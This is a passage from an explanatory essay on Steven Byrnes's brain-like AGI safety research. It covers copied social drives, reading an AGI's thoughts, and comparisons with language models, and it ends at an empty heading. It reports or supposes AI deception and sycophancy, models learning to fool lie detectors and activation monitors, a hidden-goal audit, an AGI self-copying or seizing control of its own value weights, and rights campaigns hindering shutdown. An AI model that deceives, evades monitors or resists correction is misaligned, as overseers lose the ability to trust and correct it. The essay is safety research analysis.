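Removing a drive could have side effects. If people recognize others' feelings by briefly sharing them, as Byrnes proposes, an AGI that could never feel spite might misread people who do. He suggests that engineers might have to include a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training. Some good and bad drives may also be impossible to separate. The wish for approval may be one example, since Byrnes thinks it leads people both to follow norms and to chase status.

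Marblestone agrees with the general approach. He writes in *Asterisk* that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from studying how the brain's steering subsystem teaches the learning subsystem. Byrnes finds the plan easy to explain and says that even people who want AI to advance as fast as possible sometimes like it.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours, as long as they produce safe behavior whenever the AI actually gets a chance to go rogue. This standard is sensible, and easier to meet if developers can foresee those chances. It is harder to apply to an AGI that keeps learning and inventing things. Human-like motives would at least let developers use what they know about people to guess what might go wrong, which is one of Byrnes's reasons for preferring them.

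### How much the human evidence shows

Byrnes says we won't be able to assume that everything we know about people applies to an AGI, because it won't be like a human in every respect. It would have a different body and upbringing, and could have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones. Its makers will probably understand only part of the circuitry, though Byrnes hopes they might find the 20% that accounts for 80% of human social behavior. To predict how the AGI would turn out, they would also need a theory, which nobody has, of how drives and experience combine to produce an adult's morals.

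Humans show that a mind that learns from reward can come to care about others, but they are much weaker evidence about a mind that can copy itself, rewrite its own code or overpower everyone it meets. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily make such a mind kinder. Byrnes contrasts Emmy Noether, a great mathematician and by his account a good person, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted racist theories.

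A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an August 2025 post by Byrnes, guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep harming others for gain if they could never be caught, and that many of the rest behave well because they need other people and fear the police. Byrnes agreed, and said he cites human kindness to show that kindness is possible, not that it is common. That possibility is enough to justify the research, but engineers would need to make AGI kind more reliably than evolution makes humans kind.

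### People with psychopathic traits

Some people have the ability to empathize but rarely use it. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting other hands. The areas involved in sharing those experiences were less active than they were in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. Similarly, an AGI might show empathy whenever a tester asked for it but not otherwise.

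Genes strongly influence such traits. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins at age seven and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes. If ordinary genetic variation can make people callous, a modest mistake in an AGI's drives might make it callous too. For this reason, Byrnes plans to study personality differences to learn which inborn settings lead to which kinds of adult, so that engineers could aim for the right kind.

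### Whose suffering counts

People can be cruel without lacking compassion. Another reader of Byrnes's 2025 post pointed out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, though many people saw slaves suffer every day, and that few people today object to eating meat. Fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend" wouldn't prevent this, because the drive also depends on recognizing that someone is there to care about.

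*From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization* (Fiske, 2009) describes how people judge others by warmth and competence. Groups that score lowest on both, such as homeless people, tend to evoke disgust, and brain areas for thinking about other minds respond to them less. People may also avoid empathy because it is tiring. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes a study in which people who expected empathy with a stigmatized person to be exhausting saw that person as less human, but people who were told it would be inspiring did not. An AGI with a copied compassion drive would have a similar reason to avoid empathy.

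The reader concluded that much of morality comes from culture and deliberate reasoning, and would rather have the world run by a being with the morals of Anthropic's Claude Opus than by a random human. Byrnes replied that moral movements draw on inborn feelings, and that people don't campaign about things that don't stir those feelings, such as whether trees have an even number of leaves. Xenophobia also draws on inborn feelings. Byrnes and the reader could both be right if drives make people care and culture helps determine whom they care about. Engineers who copied the drives would still have to make sure the AGI cared about the right people.

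An AGI could also care about too many things. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, tried to protect the company's language model LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Byrnes considers this misplaced sympathy. An AGI might feel the same way about other AIs, or even treat them as its own kind and humans as outsiders. Language models show a faint hint of this. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues reported that models choosing between products, or between scientific papers, favored those described by a language model, and did so more than human judges, though this may only have been a preference for the style of the descriptions.

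Byrnes would use detectors for human faces and voices to direct the AGI's concern towards people. He expects it to treat animals well because people want it to. But the detectors only start the learning, and what the AGI learns could extend to things that resemble people. An AI with an animated face and a human voice would set off the detectors too.

### When sympathy goes too far

Even well-directed sympathy can be dangerous. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes writes that sympathy gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, or to force a lobotomy on someone. He thinks most people don't want to do such things because their desire for approval usually outweighs that motive. An AGI would therefore need both drives in the right balance.

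He argues that there must be some intermediate strength at which sympathy matters to the AGI without overriding everything else. If sympathy were extremely strong, the AGI would pursue pleasure for everyone no matter what else was lost, and if it were extremely weak, it would have no effect. This is plausible, but the safe range could be narrow, and a strength that was safe for an AGI with few options might not be safe once it had more.

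An AGI that wanted everyone to be blissful and also respected social norms might gradually change the norms until they allowed what it wanted. Byrnes answers that human culture drifts because nobody is steering it, whereas a superintelligence would notice the drift and object to it. But it would have a reason to object only if it was attached to the values people hold now, rather than just wanting to follow whatever norms were current.

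### Flattery, and changing what people approve of

The wish for approval is supposed to keep sympathy in check, but it has problems of its own. An AGI that wants people to be pleased right away will flatter them. If it wants their approval in the long run, it might get more by changing the people, even by brainwashing them. Flattery, the milder problem, already occurs in current AI. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

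Byrnes doubts that engineers could solve this by choosing a good person for the AGI to admire. Suppose they choose Hugh, who values honesty. Hugh will sometimes approve of honest work and sometimes of work that only looks honest. The AGI gets its reward whenever Hugh approves, so it learns to win his approval. Byrnes also expects the AGI to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because Hugh reacts immediately to how it comes across.

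Byrnes prefers a less direct method. He suggests giving an AGI a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. It might then admire clear, honest thinkers and take pride in being one, even when people didn't want to hear what it had to say. Similarly, a man who loves wine might come to admire people who know about it and want to be like them, rather than taking pride in knowing about wine because his friends admire people who do. Byrnes calls the resulting system a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and would have it study the dangers of superintelligence and explain its findings.

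This is currently Byrnes's favorite plan, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail. It depends heavily on his view of how he became honest, and he isn't sure how the mechanism works. Plenty of people love to understand things and still lie or keep what they learn to themselves. Replying to a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he said he hadn't meant to imply that an AGI with a drive for approval was definitely a great plan.

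### Unchecked power

For a long time, Byrnes kept changing his mind about whether human decency depends on some chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans so secure that the idea of getting caught would never occur to it.

Byrnes noticed that he also worries about getting caught in lies that nobody would mind, and that he isn't bothered by annoying people when he is confident he is right. He decided that he mainly cares about being an honest person. People also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they could not brainwash into approving of them. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if engineers set them up correctly.

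Experiments on power are less encouraging. In a 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and colleagues, leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more ways to profit at the group's expense took more for themselves. Honest people started out less corrupt, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Byrnes thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for three decades. But unlike Lee, a superintelligence might not need other people's cooperation.

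Parents may be a better comparison, since they have almost complete power over a baby and most of them use it lovingly. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI* describes parental love as evolution's solution to the alignment problem in one special case, but acknowledges that some parents neglect or abuse their children. An AGI with parental feelings towards humans might be gentle with them. It might also overrule them, as parents overrule their children, and humans might never outgrow its authority the way children outgrow their parents'.

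### Updating desires too much or too little

An AGI with good motives would still have to keep them as it learned. Engineers couldn't stop it from learning facts without making it useless. They could stop or limit changes to its desires, but it is hard to know when they should.

Suppose an AGI gets its reward from a detector for contented faces, and early training has led it to rate the idea of sedating people at −5. It then sees a hospital patient smiling on morphine, and the detector, which doesn't distinguish this smile from any other, gives a reward of 10. If each such patient moves the rating a tenth of the way toward 10, it rises to −3.5, then −2.15, −0.94 and 0.16, so after four patients the AGI rates sedating people positively. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how constant updating can make an AGI's desires match the flaws in its reward.

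Engineers could instead stop the updates while the value was still −5. But the AGI's ideas would keep changing, and an old desire might no longer mean what it used to. Suppose the AGI wants humans to flourish and has to decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Doing so would help him in some ways and harm him in others. Byrnes thinks a person would keep imagining the situation and noticing how it felt. An AGI without human social instincts couldn't do that, so it might choose almost at random, or replace its old idea of flourishing with new ideas it didn't care about. One reader doubted this, because language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes replied that they learned to do so by imitating people.

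He thinks the brain avoids part of the problem because it learns what other people's feelings are like when those people are present, and doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. He imagines a powerful being offering him a small treat for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' deaths is itself unpleasant. An AGI that lost reward only when someone caught it would learn to press the button.

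In 2026 Byrnes partly withdrew this explanation. He had associated pausing the updates with kindness, but now thinks that pausing alone produces things like phobias, in which a fear lasts because nothing corrects it. The important part of the story is that the reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy.

Byrnes leans towards letting an AGI's desires keep changing, as human desires do, and trusting it to protect the values it considers important. Locking in a value such as "torture is bad" would make the AGI more predictable, but locking in today's values generally would prevent moral progress. His choice makes sense if the AGI starts with good values, but an AGI that starts with bad values will protect those too.

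### Could a good childhood help?

Raising an AGI in a loving family, as people new to the subject often suggest, can't replace social instincts. Travis, a chimpanzee whose owners in Connecticut had raised him from infancy, nearly killed a family friend in 2009. *Endogenous alignment* (2026) argues that rewards and punishments work on children because children have instincts that make them teachable, and it endorses Byrnes's research for this reason.

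In 2017 David Jilk and colleagues proposed a loving upbringing for an AGI that already had human-like social drives. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as a form of training but might be too slow. If an AGI could think 1,000 times faster than a person, it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. But 2,000 hours of live conversation with people would take 12 weeks, even without breaks. Ten copies could each talk to a different person and combine what they had learned, which would cut this to just over a week.

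Byrnes would rather have the AGI learn mostly by watching videos, which developers can speed up. They could also label the people worth admiring, which would give them more control than parents have over whom their teenagers admire. Some evidence suggests that this kind of learning can create concern for others. USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose happiness the researchers had linked to rewards, and continued to care after the rewards stopped. But these people already had human social instincts, so the result doesn't show what the training would do without those instincts.

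The effects of a good childhood could also fade, because the AGI would keep learning after it left its training environment. Byrnes compares the AGI to children who move to a distant city and gradually adopt habits that suit them there. He notes that identical twins raised in different families in the same country are about as similar in personality as identical twins raised together. As a first approximation, he would ignore childhood and ask how the AGI's drives would respond to the real world.

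He still thinks childhood matters to some degree. People from very different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect can do lasting harm. A British study followed children adopted from Romanian orphanages and found that many who had spent more than six months there still had social or attention problems as young adults, though about a fifth never had any. An AGI's early desires could matter even more if it did something irreversible, or edited its own code to keep those desires, before later experience could change them. A good childhood might therefore be most useful for getting an AGI safely through its first important decisions.

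### The AGI's own interests

Copying human drives might also create a being that people could wrong. Byrnes expects any brain-like AGI to be conscious, whether or not its makers want it to be. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people shouldn't create such a being before they know what they are doing, because they couldn't undo it. Social drives could make the problem worse, since an AGI that craved approval might suffer when people ignored it, and its makers would have given it that craving for their own benefit. Byrnes says he hasn't thought about this much and has no good answers. He suggests, though, that if AGI ended up replacing humanity, an AGI with social instincts might be better than a controlled one, because it would have a better chance of carrying on human values.

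If AGIs have interests, an AGI that cares about other AIs isn't necessarily making a mistake. Its makers would have to decide how much those interests should count compared with human ones, and copying human instincts wouldn't settle that question.

Byrnes expects many people to care about AGIs whatever philosophers conclude, especially if the AGIs are charming and have cute faces, and he expects calls to give them rights and independence. That could make it harder to switch off or retrain an AGI with badly copied instincts. But competition could push developers to replace generous AGIs with selfish ones that get more done.

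## Whether people could read a brain-like AGI's thoughts

A badly copied instinct would be less dangerous if people could see what an AGI was planning before it acted. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Byrnes has met a number of people who think interpretability alone would make brain-like AGI safe. He thinks it could be one part of a plan.

Suppose an AGI is designing solar cells. Its world model contains unlabeled patterns of activity for the test laboratory, the engineer who can switch the AGI off, and ideas no human has ever had. Its value function assigns a number to any thought made from these patterns. To catch a bad plan, people would have to know both what a thought was about and what value it had. From a value of 0.9 alone, they would learn only that the AGI wanted something, and from the engineer's pattern alone, only that it was thinking about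 her, perhaps for innocent reasons. They would also have to keep reading both as the AGI learned new concepts and came to want new things.

### Why it might be easier than reading a language model

In a language model, the same parameters hold its knowledge, its habits of speech and whatever serves as its goals. A brain-like AGI would have separate parts for its knowledge, its learned values and its reward function. Its programmers would know which part held the values, but not what those values were about.

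Byrnes points out that they could also split the value of a thought according to the drives behind it, by training a separate critic for each drive. For one thought, the results might be:

value = 0.1 (curiosity) + 0.2 (progress on the task) + 0.6 (approval) = 0.9

The engineers might have no idea what the thought was about, but they would see that the AGI liked it mainly because it expected approval, even if that approval was ten steps away. They could also cut the weight on approval to zero, which would reduce the thought's value to 0.3 and might make the AGI drop the idea at once. Byrnes compares this control to a car's steering wheel, but he isn't sure how people should use it, because a driver can see the road and the engineers might not know what the AGI is thinking about. An AGI with long-term goals would also want to control the weights itself.

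Engineers could add more thought assessors, the learned circuits that predict particular signals from activity in the cortex. Byrnes suggests 30,000 of them, one for every word in a dictionary, trained on labeled videos and sending their output only to the programmers. He calls this "ersatz interpretability" because the assessors detect only what someone chose in advance. It also has what he calls the first-person problem. A video of Alice deceiving Bob can train an assessor to recognize Alice's deception, but that isn't the same as the AGI's own plan to deceive. Labeling the AGI's own actions would come closer to capturing such plans, but people can label only the lies they notice.

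An AGI that planned explicitly, imagining its options in turn like Johnson and Redish's rats at the fork in the maze, might also reveal those options in its activity. But the researchers could interpret the rats' activity because they knew which cells fired at each place in the maze. If an AGI's plan involved things people had never seen, nobody could have learned beforehand which activity represented them.

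Only a small share of the cortex's neurons are active at any moment, and some neurons elsewhere in the brain respond to very specific things. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described a neuron in one patient's hippocampus that fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name. Language models are harder to read because they usually spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. But the Halle Berry neuron isn't typical of the brain. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, a region especially important for planning, respond to combinations of things.

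Hawkins's theory would help the most with reading an AGI's thoughts, if it is right. He thinks the cortex stores everything it knows, including abstract ideas such as democracy, in reference frames, which are coordinate systems like the one Monty builds for a mug. Researchers can plot Monty's model of a mug and see a mug. Some evidence suggests that people organize abstract knowledge this way. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues had volunteers imagine birds whose necks and legs changed length. Brain scans showed a pattern like the one produced by grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. But the researchers had chosen the two lengths, so they knew what the axes meant. Nobody knows what the axes would be for honesty, and Byrnes doubts that a description in terms of objects in space could capture it, or even daytime.

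### Byrnes's four difficulties

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes calls the comparison with language models a red herring. He thinks people would still face four difficulties even if a brain-like AGI were easier to read than a language model.

Some knowledge may be hard to put into words, like the thousands of learned habits that a charismatic salesperson relies on. Someone might find the pattern in her brain that makes her lower her voice at the right moment and still be unable to describe what she knows. People could safely ignore a lot of knowledge like this, but an AGI's overseers would particularly want to understand its skill at handling people.

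There would also be millions of entries. At two hours each, five million entries would take 10 million hours, or about 5,000 working years. Software can do some of this work. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in a test of how well they predicted the neuron's activity. AI has improved a lot since then, so the amount of work may soon stop being a serious obstacle, though people would need some reason to trust the AI that did the reading.

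The AGI would also keep changing as it ran, and studies of real brains suggest that this could make its thoughts much harder to read. In 2021 Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues reported that they had trained a simple program to identify smells from activity in a mouse's olfactory cortex. On recordings from 32 days later, the same program did little better than chance. The patterns changed more slowly for smells the mouse encountered every day. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues had found that only 15–25% of the hippocampal cells active in a familiar place on one day were active there on another. Those cells were still enough to work out where the mouse was weeks later. Engineers would have an easier job than neuroscientists, since they could record every unit and keep retraining the program that reads them. But they would still need new labeled examples, which would be hard to get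 for concepts that only the AGI had.

The last difficulty Byrnes raises is competition. If a careful company keeps pausing its AGI to analyze it, a careless company can run its own without pausing and overtake the careful one. A rule that made everyone pause would solve this, but it would be very hard to enforce if Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could soon train such a system.

### What researchers can read today

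Researchers can read parts of what happens inside language models, even without the reasoning that many models write out before answering. In 2024 Anthropic looked for up to 34 million "features" in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, using a method that separates overlapping concepts. One feature stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up, the model claimed to be the bridge. But they found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could name them all. In 2025 Anthropic traced how another model chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. It reported that a person needed several hours to understand what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words.

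Reading motives is harder, though there has been some success. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. That is encouraging, but the training data also contained clues, and the model had no chance to change in response to the investigation.

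*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples of findings that have improved AI systems. One is "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern, whose discovery led to better designs for other networks. But improving a network takes much less understanding than showing that it has no dangerous plans. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, says its author doesn't trust any current lie detector for AI. It also describes the use of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety assessments as experimental, and says their conclusions don't depend on it.

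Neuroscientists can read less of a human brain because they can't record most of it. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues scanned three people for about 16 hours each while they listened to stories. A program trained on one person's scans could give the gist of a new story from scans of that person hearing it. When one person heard a speaker say that she didn't have her driver's license yet, the program produced a sentence about someone who hadn't started learning to drive. A program trained on one person didn't work on another, and people could spoil the result by silently naming animals. Implants can recover words more accurately. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used electrodes in the brain's movement areas to decode imagined sentences with up to 74% accuracy. But the volunteers were silently saying sentences the researchers had given them, and a plan doesn't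 have to take the form of a sentence.

The naming of animals is a concern for reading an AGI's thoughts because it shows that a mind can learn to spoil a reading without understanding how the reading works. Byrnes similarly notes that people can't cry at will but can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain.

### Putting the readings into the reward

Engineers could also feed readings of an AGI's thoughts back into training, so that it lost reward for thinking about deceiving someone, whether or not it got caught. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes says human social instincts already do this in a rudimentary way, since they can respond to what a person believes about an absent friend.

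Most safety researchers think it would be a serious mistake to train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that such training partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "the most forbidden technique". For example, suppose a detector measures deception by the activity of one neuron, which is at 0.9 when a language model is about to lie, and training penalizes the model whenever that neuron is active. The reading would fall to 0 if the model stopped lying, but also if it carried the same information in a different neuron.

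Experiments show that both can happen. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues altered prompts so that a language model would obey harmful requests while its internal activity looked harmless. Detectors that had caught every harmful request sometimes caught none of the altered ones, and the model still obeyed about 90% of the time. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help choose which answers a model should learn from. Under some conditions the model learned to fool the detector and was deceptive more than 85% of the time. The model became honest when the detector caught enough lies or the training kept the model close to its original behavior.

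Byrnes fully accepts the argument about language models, but *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) argues that a brain-like design avoids the most obvious version of the problem. In a language model, the penalty changes the same parameters that represent the deception. In the brain, he says, beliefs change when predictions fail, while desires change in response to reward. People don't stop believing that a friend is ill just because the belief is unpleasant. The detector reads the beliefs, but the reward it produces trains only the desires, so no learning rule directly pushes the beliefs to become unreadable.

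A week later Byrnes added a note saying that this was too simple. Suppose an honest report earns 0.5. A deceptive one earns 1, but if the detector flags the deceptive thought, a penalty of 5 brings the total to −4. Now suppose the AGI happens to think about the same deception in a way the detector misses. That earns the full 1, so the AGI learns to think that way more often, even though the penalty didn't create the undetected thought. An AGI could also learn to deceive undetected in stages, if thoughts that triggered the detector a little less earned a little more.

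Byrnes still considers this much less hopeless than using the same method on a language model. He is right that the separation removes one source of pressure, but how much that helps depends on how often the AGI would find an undetected version of a bad thought. A very capable AGI would probably have many ways to think about the same act.

One reader suggested that human compassion survives because understanding other people is useful, which keeps the brain's readings accurate. Byrnes replied that the understanding could stay accurate but stop triggering compassion, and he thinks this happens to people often. Another reader doubted that the brain reads its own world model for anything as complicated as caring about others. Byrnes's main evidence is that people care about friends they can't see. In a comment on *goodfire and training on interpretability*, he added that compassion doesn't fade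 with age. Both observations fit his account, but neither shows which circuits are responsible.

Some researchers want to try these methods on language models now. Goodfire's *intentional design* says that developers can't steer a model during training, so they have to train it, test it and guess what to change. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this argument. Goodfire also lists a February 2026 paper by Prasad and colleagues on using internal features as rewards to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The DeepMind researcher's essay points out that all training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behavior, and argues that there is no basic reason to rule out measures of internal activity. Its critics reply that developers need a test they haven't trained against. They also expect AI companies to adopt any method that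 seems to work before anyone has checked whether it hides the problem.

The main worry in the essay is about retraining the detector every few steps, because the model might end up with thoughts that no such detector could read. If developers leave the detector fixed, they may be able to build a new one afterwards. This is a problem for brain-like AGI, because an AGI that never stops learning would need new detectors often.

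### What would be good enough

People could focus on the irreversible acts that worry Byrnes most, such as an AGI copying itself to outside computers, instead of trying to read every thought. A detector that could recognize plans for even a few of these acts, including plans the AGI had never carried out, would be very useful.

The usefulness of a deception detector depends on when people use it. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested one that caught 95–99% of a language model's deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. They considered this too weak to rely on. If an AGI had 10 thoughts a second and people checked them all, the same error rate would produce about 8,640 false alarms a day, far too many to investigate. If they checked only before irreversible actions, and the AGI took 20 of those a day, they would get about one false alarm every five days. Pausing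 the AGI that rarely would reduce a company's lead only slightly.

Even a poor detector could catch a long conspiracy. If it noticed only 10% of deceptive thoughts, its chance of catching at least one in 50 would be:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

This holds only if the misses are independent. If the AGI thinks about its plot in a way the detector always misses, 50 thoughts are no easier to catch than one. Several detectors that work in different ways would help, and developers would have to keep at least one of them out of training.

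Byrnes is also cautiously optimistic about a simpler alarm that would go off when an AGI's concepts stopped fitting its situation. The alarm would work even if nobody could tell what the AGI was thinking. When the alarm went off, the AGI could treat whatever it was considering as a bad idea. If this happened too often, the AGI would do nothing useful, and Byrnes expects its programmers would keep lowering the alarm's sensitivity until the AGI was useful again.

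## Whether brain-like AGI would be harder to align than language models

Language models are hard to read too, but millions of people use them and they mostly behave well. Byrnes doesn't think this is a front for secret scheming. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that it comes from the way developers train language models, and that brain-like AGI wouldn't inherit it. The two kinds of system differ in five ways that affect alignment:

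| | Language models today | Brain-like AGI, as Byrnes expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Where competent behavior comes from | Mostly imitation of human text | Planning and reward |
| What the reward does | Favors some existing habits over others | Builds habits and desires from nothing |
| Change during use | Parameters usually stay fixed | Constant change with no set limit |
| Supervision by weaker AIs | Fairly practical | Hard, because the supervisor would have to learn everything the AGI learns |
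| Reasoning | Often written out in words | Unlabeled activity |

### How imitation could make a model decent

Byrnes calls the effect of pretraining "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because the model learns to write as people do in its training data, without any desire to imitate them. When a model makes up a book title, he thinks "hallucination" is a better word for it than "confabulation", which critics prefer, because the model's output is its prediction of what it would observe next.

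Language models pick up decent habits along with skills when they learn from human text. People who are patient with beginners online are rarely doing it as part of a plot, so a model that copies their patience usually stays patient. Still, patient behavior is weaker evidence of lasting patience in a model than in a person, because the training text includes a great deal of fiction, and models sometimes respond to strange situations in ways no person would. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users.

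Yudkowsky has objected that language models are predictors, not imitators. Someone who posts a list of large numbers with their prime factors only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts the list has to factor the numbers. He concludes that the model's task is harder than being human, and that a mind able to do it could be quite unlike the people it sounds like. Byrnes replies that Yudkowsky is picturing human prediction. A person who predicts what someone else will say still decides separately what to say, but a pretrained model makes no such decision. This is a good answer to the worry that the model is an actor with hidden aims, but it doesn't show that the model's habits will persist in situations unlike its training text.

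### The odds for a hard proof

Byrnes says that if a language model does something clever, 99% of the explanation is that a human would have done the same in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with a partly made-up example, in which a model has to produce a difficult mathematical proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Doublings of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
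| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on preferences | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining accounts for 156 of about 164 doublings, or 95%, a little less than he claims. The exact share means little because it depends on the starting chance. If that chance were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, pretraining's share would be over 97%, even with the same later training.

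The odds also reflect ability more than character. Suppose, using invented percentages, that after pretraining 60% of a model's behavior is reliably decent, 5% is decent only until there is something to gain by betrayal, and 35% is rude or incoherent. Training on human preferences removes most of the last kind. It can't separate the first two, because they look the same to raters, so their ratio stays at 12 to 1. Byrnes illustrates this with a series of pie charts. He expects subsequent reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to increase the share of treacherous behavior, because it rewards whatever works.

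A ratio of 12 to 1 becomes even after the smaller side doubles 3.6 times. The last stage in his example supplies 4.9 doublings, so if all of that selection favored treachery, treacherous behavior would end up 2.5 times as common as decent behavior. In practice, most of the selection would favor better mathematics. But a small amount of reinforcement learning could ruin a model's character even if nearly all its ability came from imitation, so Byrnes's case for the safety of language models depends on what developers reward as well as how much they reward it.

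### Does reinforcement learning add ability or select it?

For his last figure, Byrnes cites *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), though he says he isn't sure how far to trust its numbers. Yue and colleagues gave models the same problems many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models that had gone through reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind rare successes on the hardest problems and found that most of it was sound, so luck wasn't the main explanation.

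Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that this kind of test can hide new abilities. Developers typically let a model try each training problem about eight times. If it succeeds once, its chance per attempt is probably around one in eight, and its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is:

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1

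More training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems it could solve before. Chen and colleagues found that the model learned early in training to solve some problems the original had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, it solved more problems in 256 attempts than the original did on difficult benchmarks.

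In reinforcement learning, a model learns little from a problem it always fails, because every attempt gets the same reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a teacher supply worked solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the edge of the model's ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. This shows that training can raise the limit of a model's ability, but the model got past that limit by first imitating a teacher, which is close to what Byrnes would have predicted.

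The best evidence against him comes from mazes. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a model that works with images and text never solved the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved about 10% of those with two turns. If the model had originally succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, 512 attempts at one maze would usually have produced no successes, but attempts across many mazes should have produced some. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, similar to Byrnes's explanation of *ProRL*, that models can solve new problems when they perform the individual steps more reliably. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly says that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining, but it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

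The newest results show that changing a few word choices can produce most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which had raised its score on 120 competition problems from 10% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's next word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened about 4% of the time and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

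This supports Byrnes's view that most of the ability was there already. In his interview with Liron Shapira, he also mentioned papers that matched the results of reinforcement learning just by sampling differently from the original model. But when Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, which favors answers the original model already rates as likely, it helped a little on easier problems and gave no consistent improvement on competition problems. The few choices that reinforcement learning changed redirected everything that followed and nearly doubled the length of the answers. If a few choices can redirect a proof, they could also redirect a plan, so it isn't very reassuring that reinforcement learning changes so little.

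### A thumb on the scale

Language models do have a reward function in the form of a network trained on human ratings, so one might expect the same approach to work for brain-like AGI. Byrnes thinks it works for language models only because developers use it gently. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model:

score = predicted human rating − penalty × distance from the pretrained model

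Without the penalty for straying from its pretrained behavior, the model can find nonsense that the rating network scores highly. In *Foom & Doom 2*, an imagined critic says this is harmless because the model just prints "bean bean bean". Byrnes agrees in the case of language models, since strong training of this kind makes them less capable. But brain-like AGI has no pretrained behavior to stay close to, so it would need a strong reward to become capable, and any mistake in the rating network would then shape the goals of a capable agent.

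The argument is a reason to think one popular safety method wouldn't transfer to brain-like AGI. It depends on Byrnes's assumption, which he makes throughout, that brain-like AGI would have a much better learning algorithm than today's AI. A weaker algorithm would more often produce harmless nonsense.

### What happened as the rewards grew

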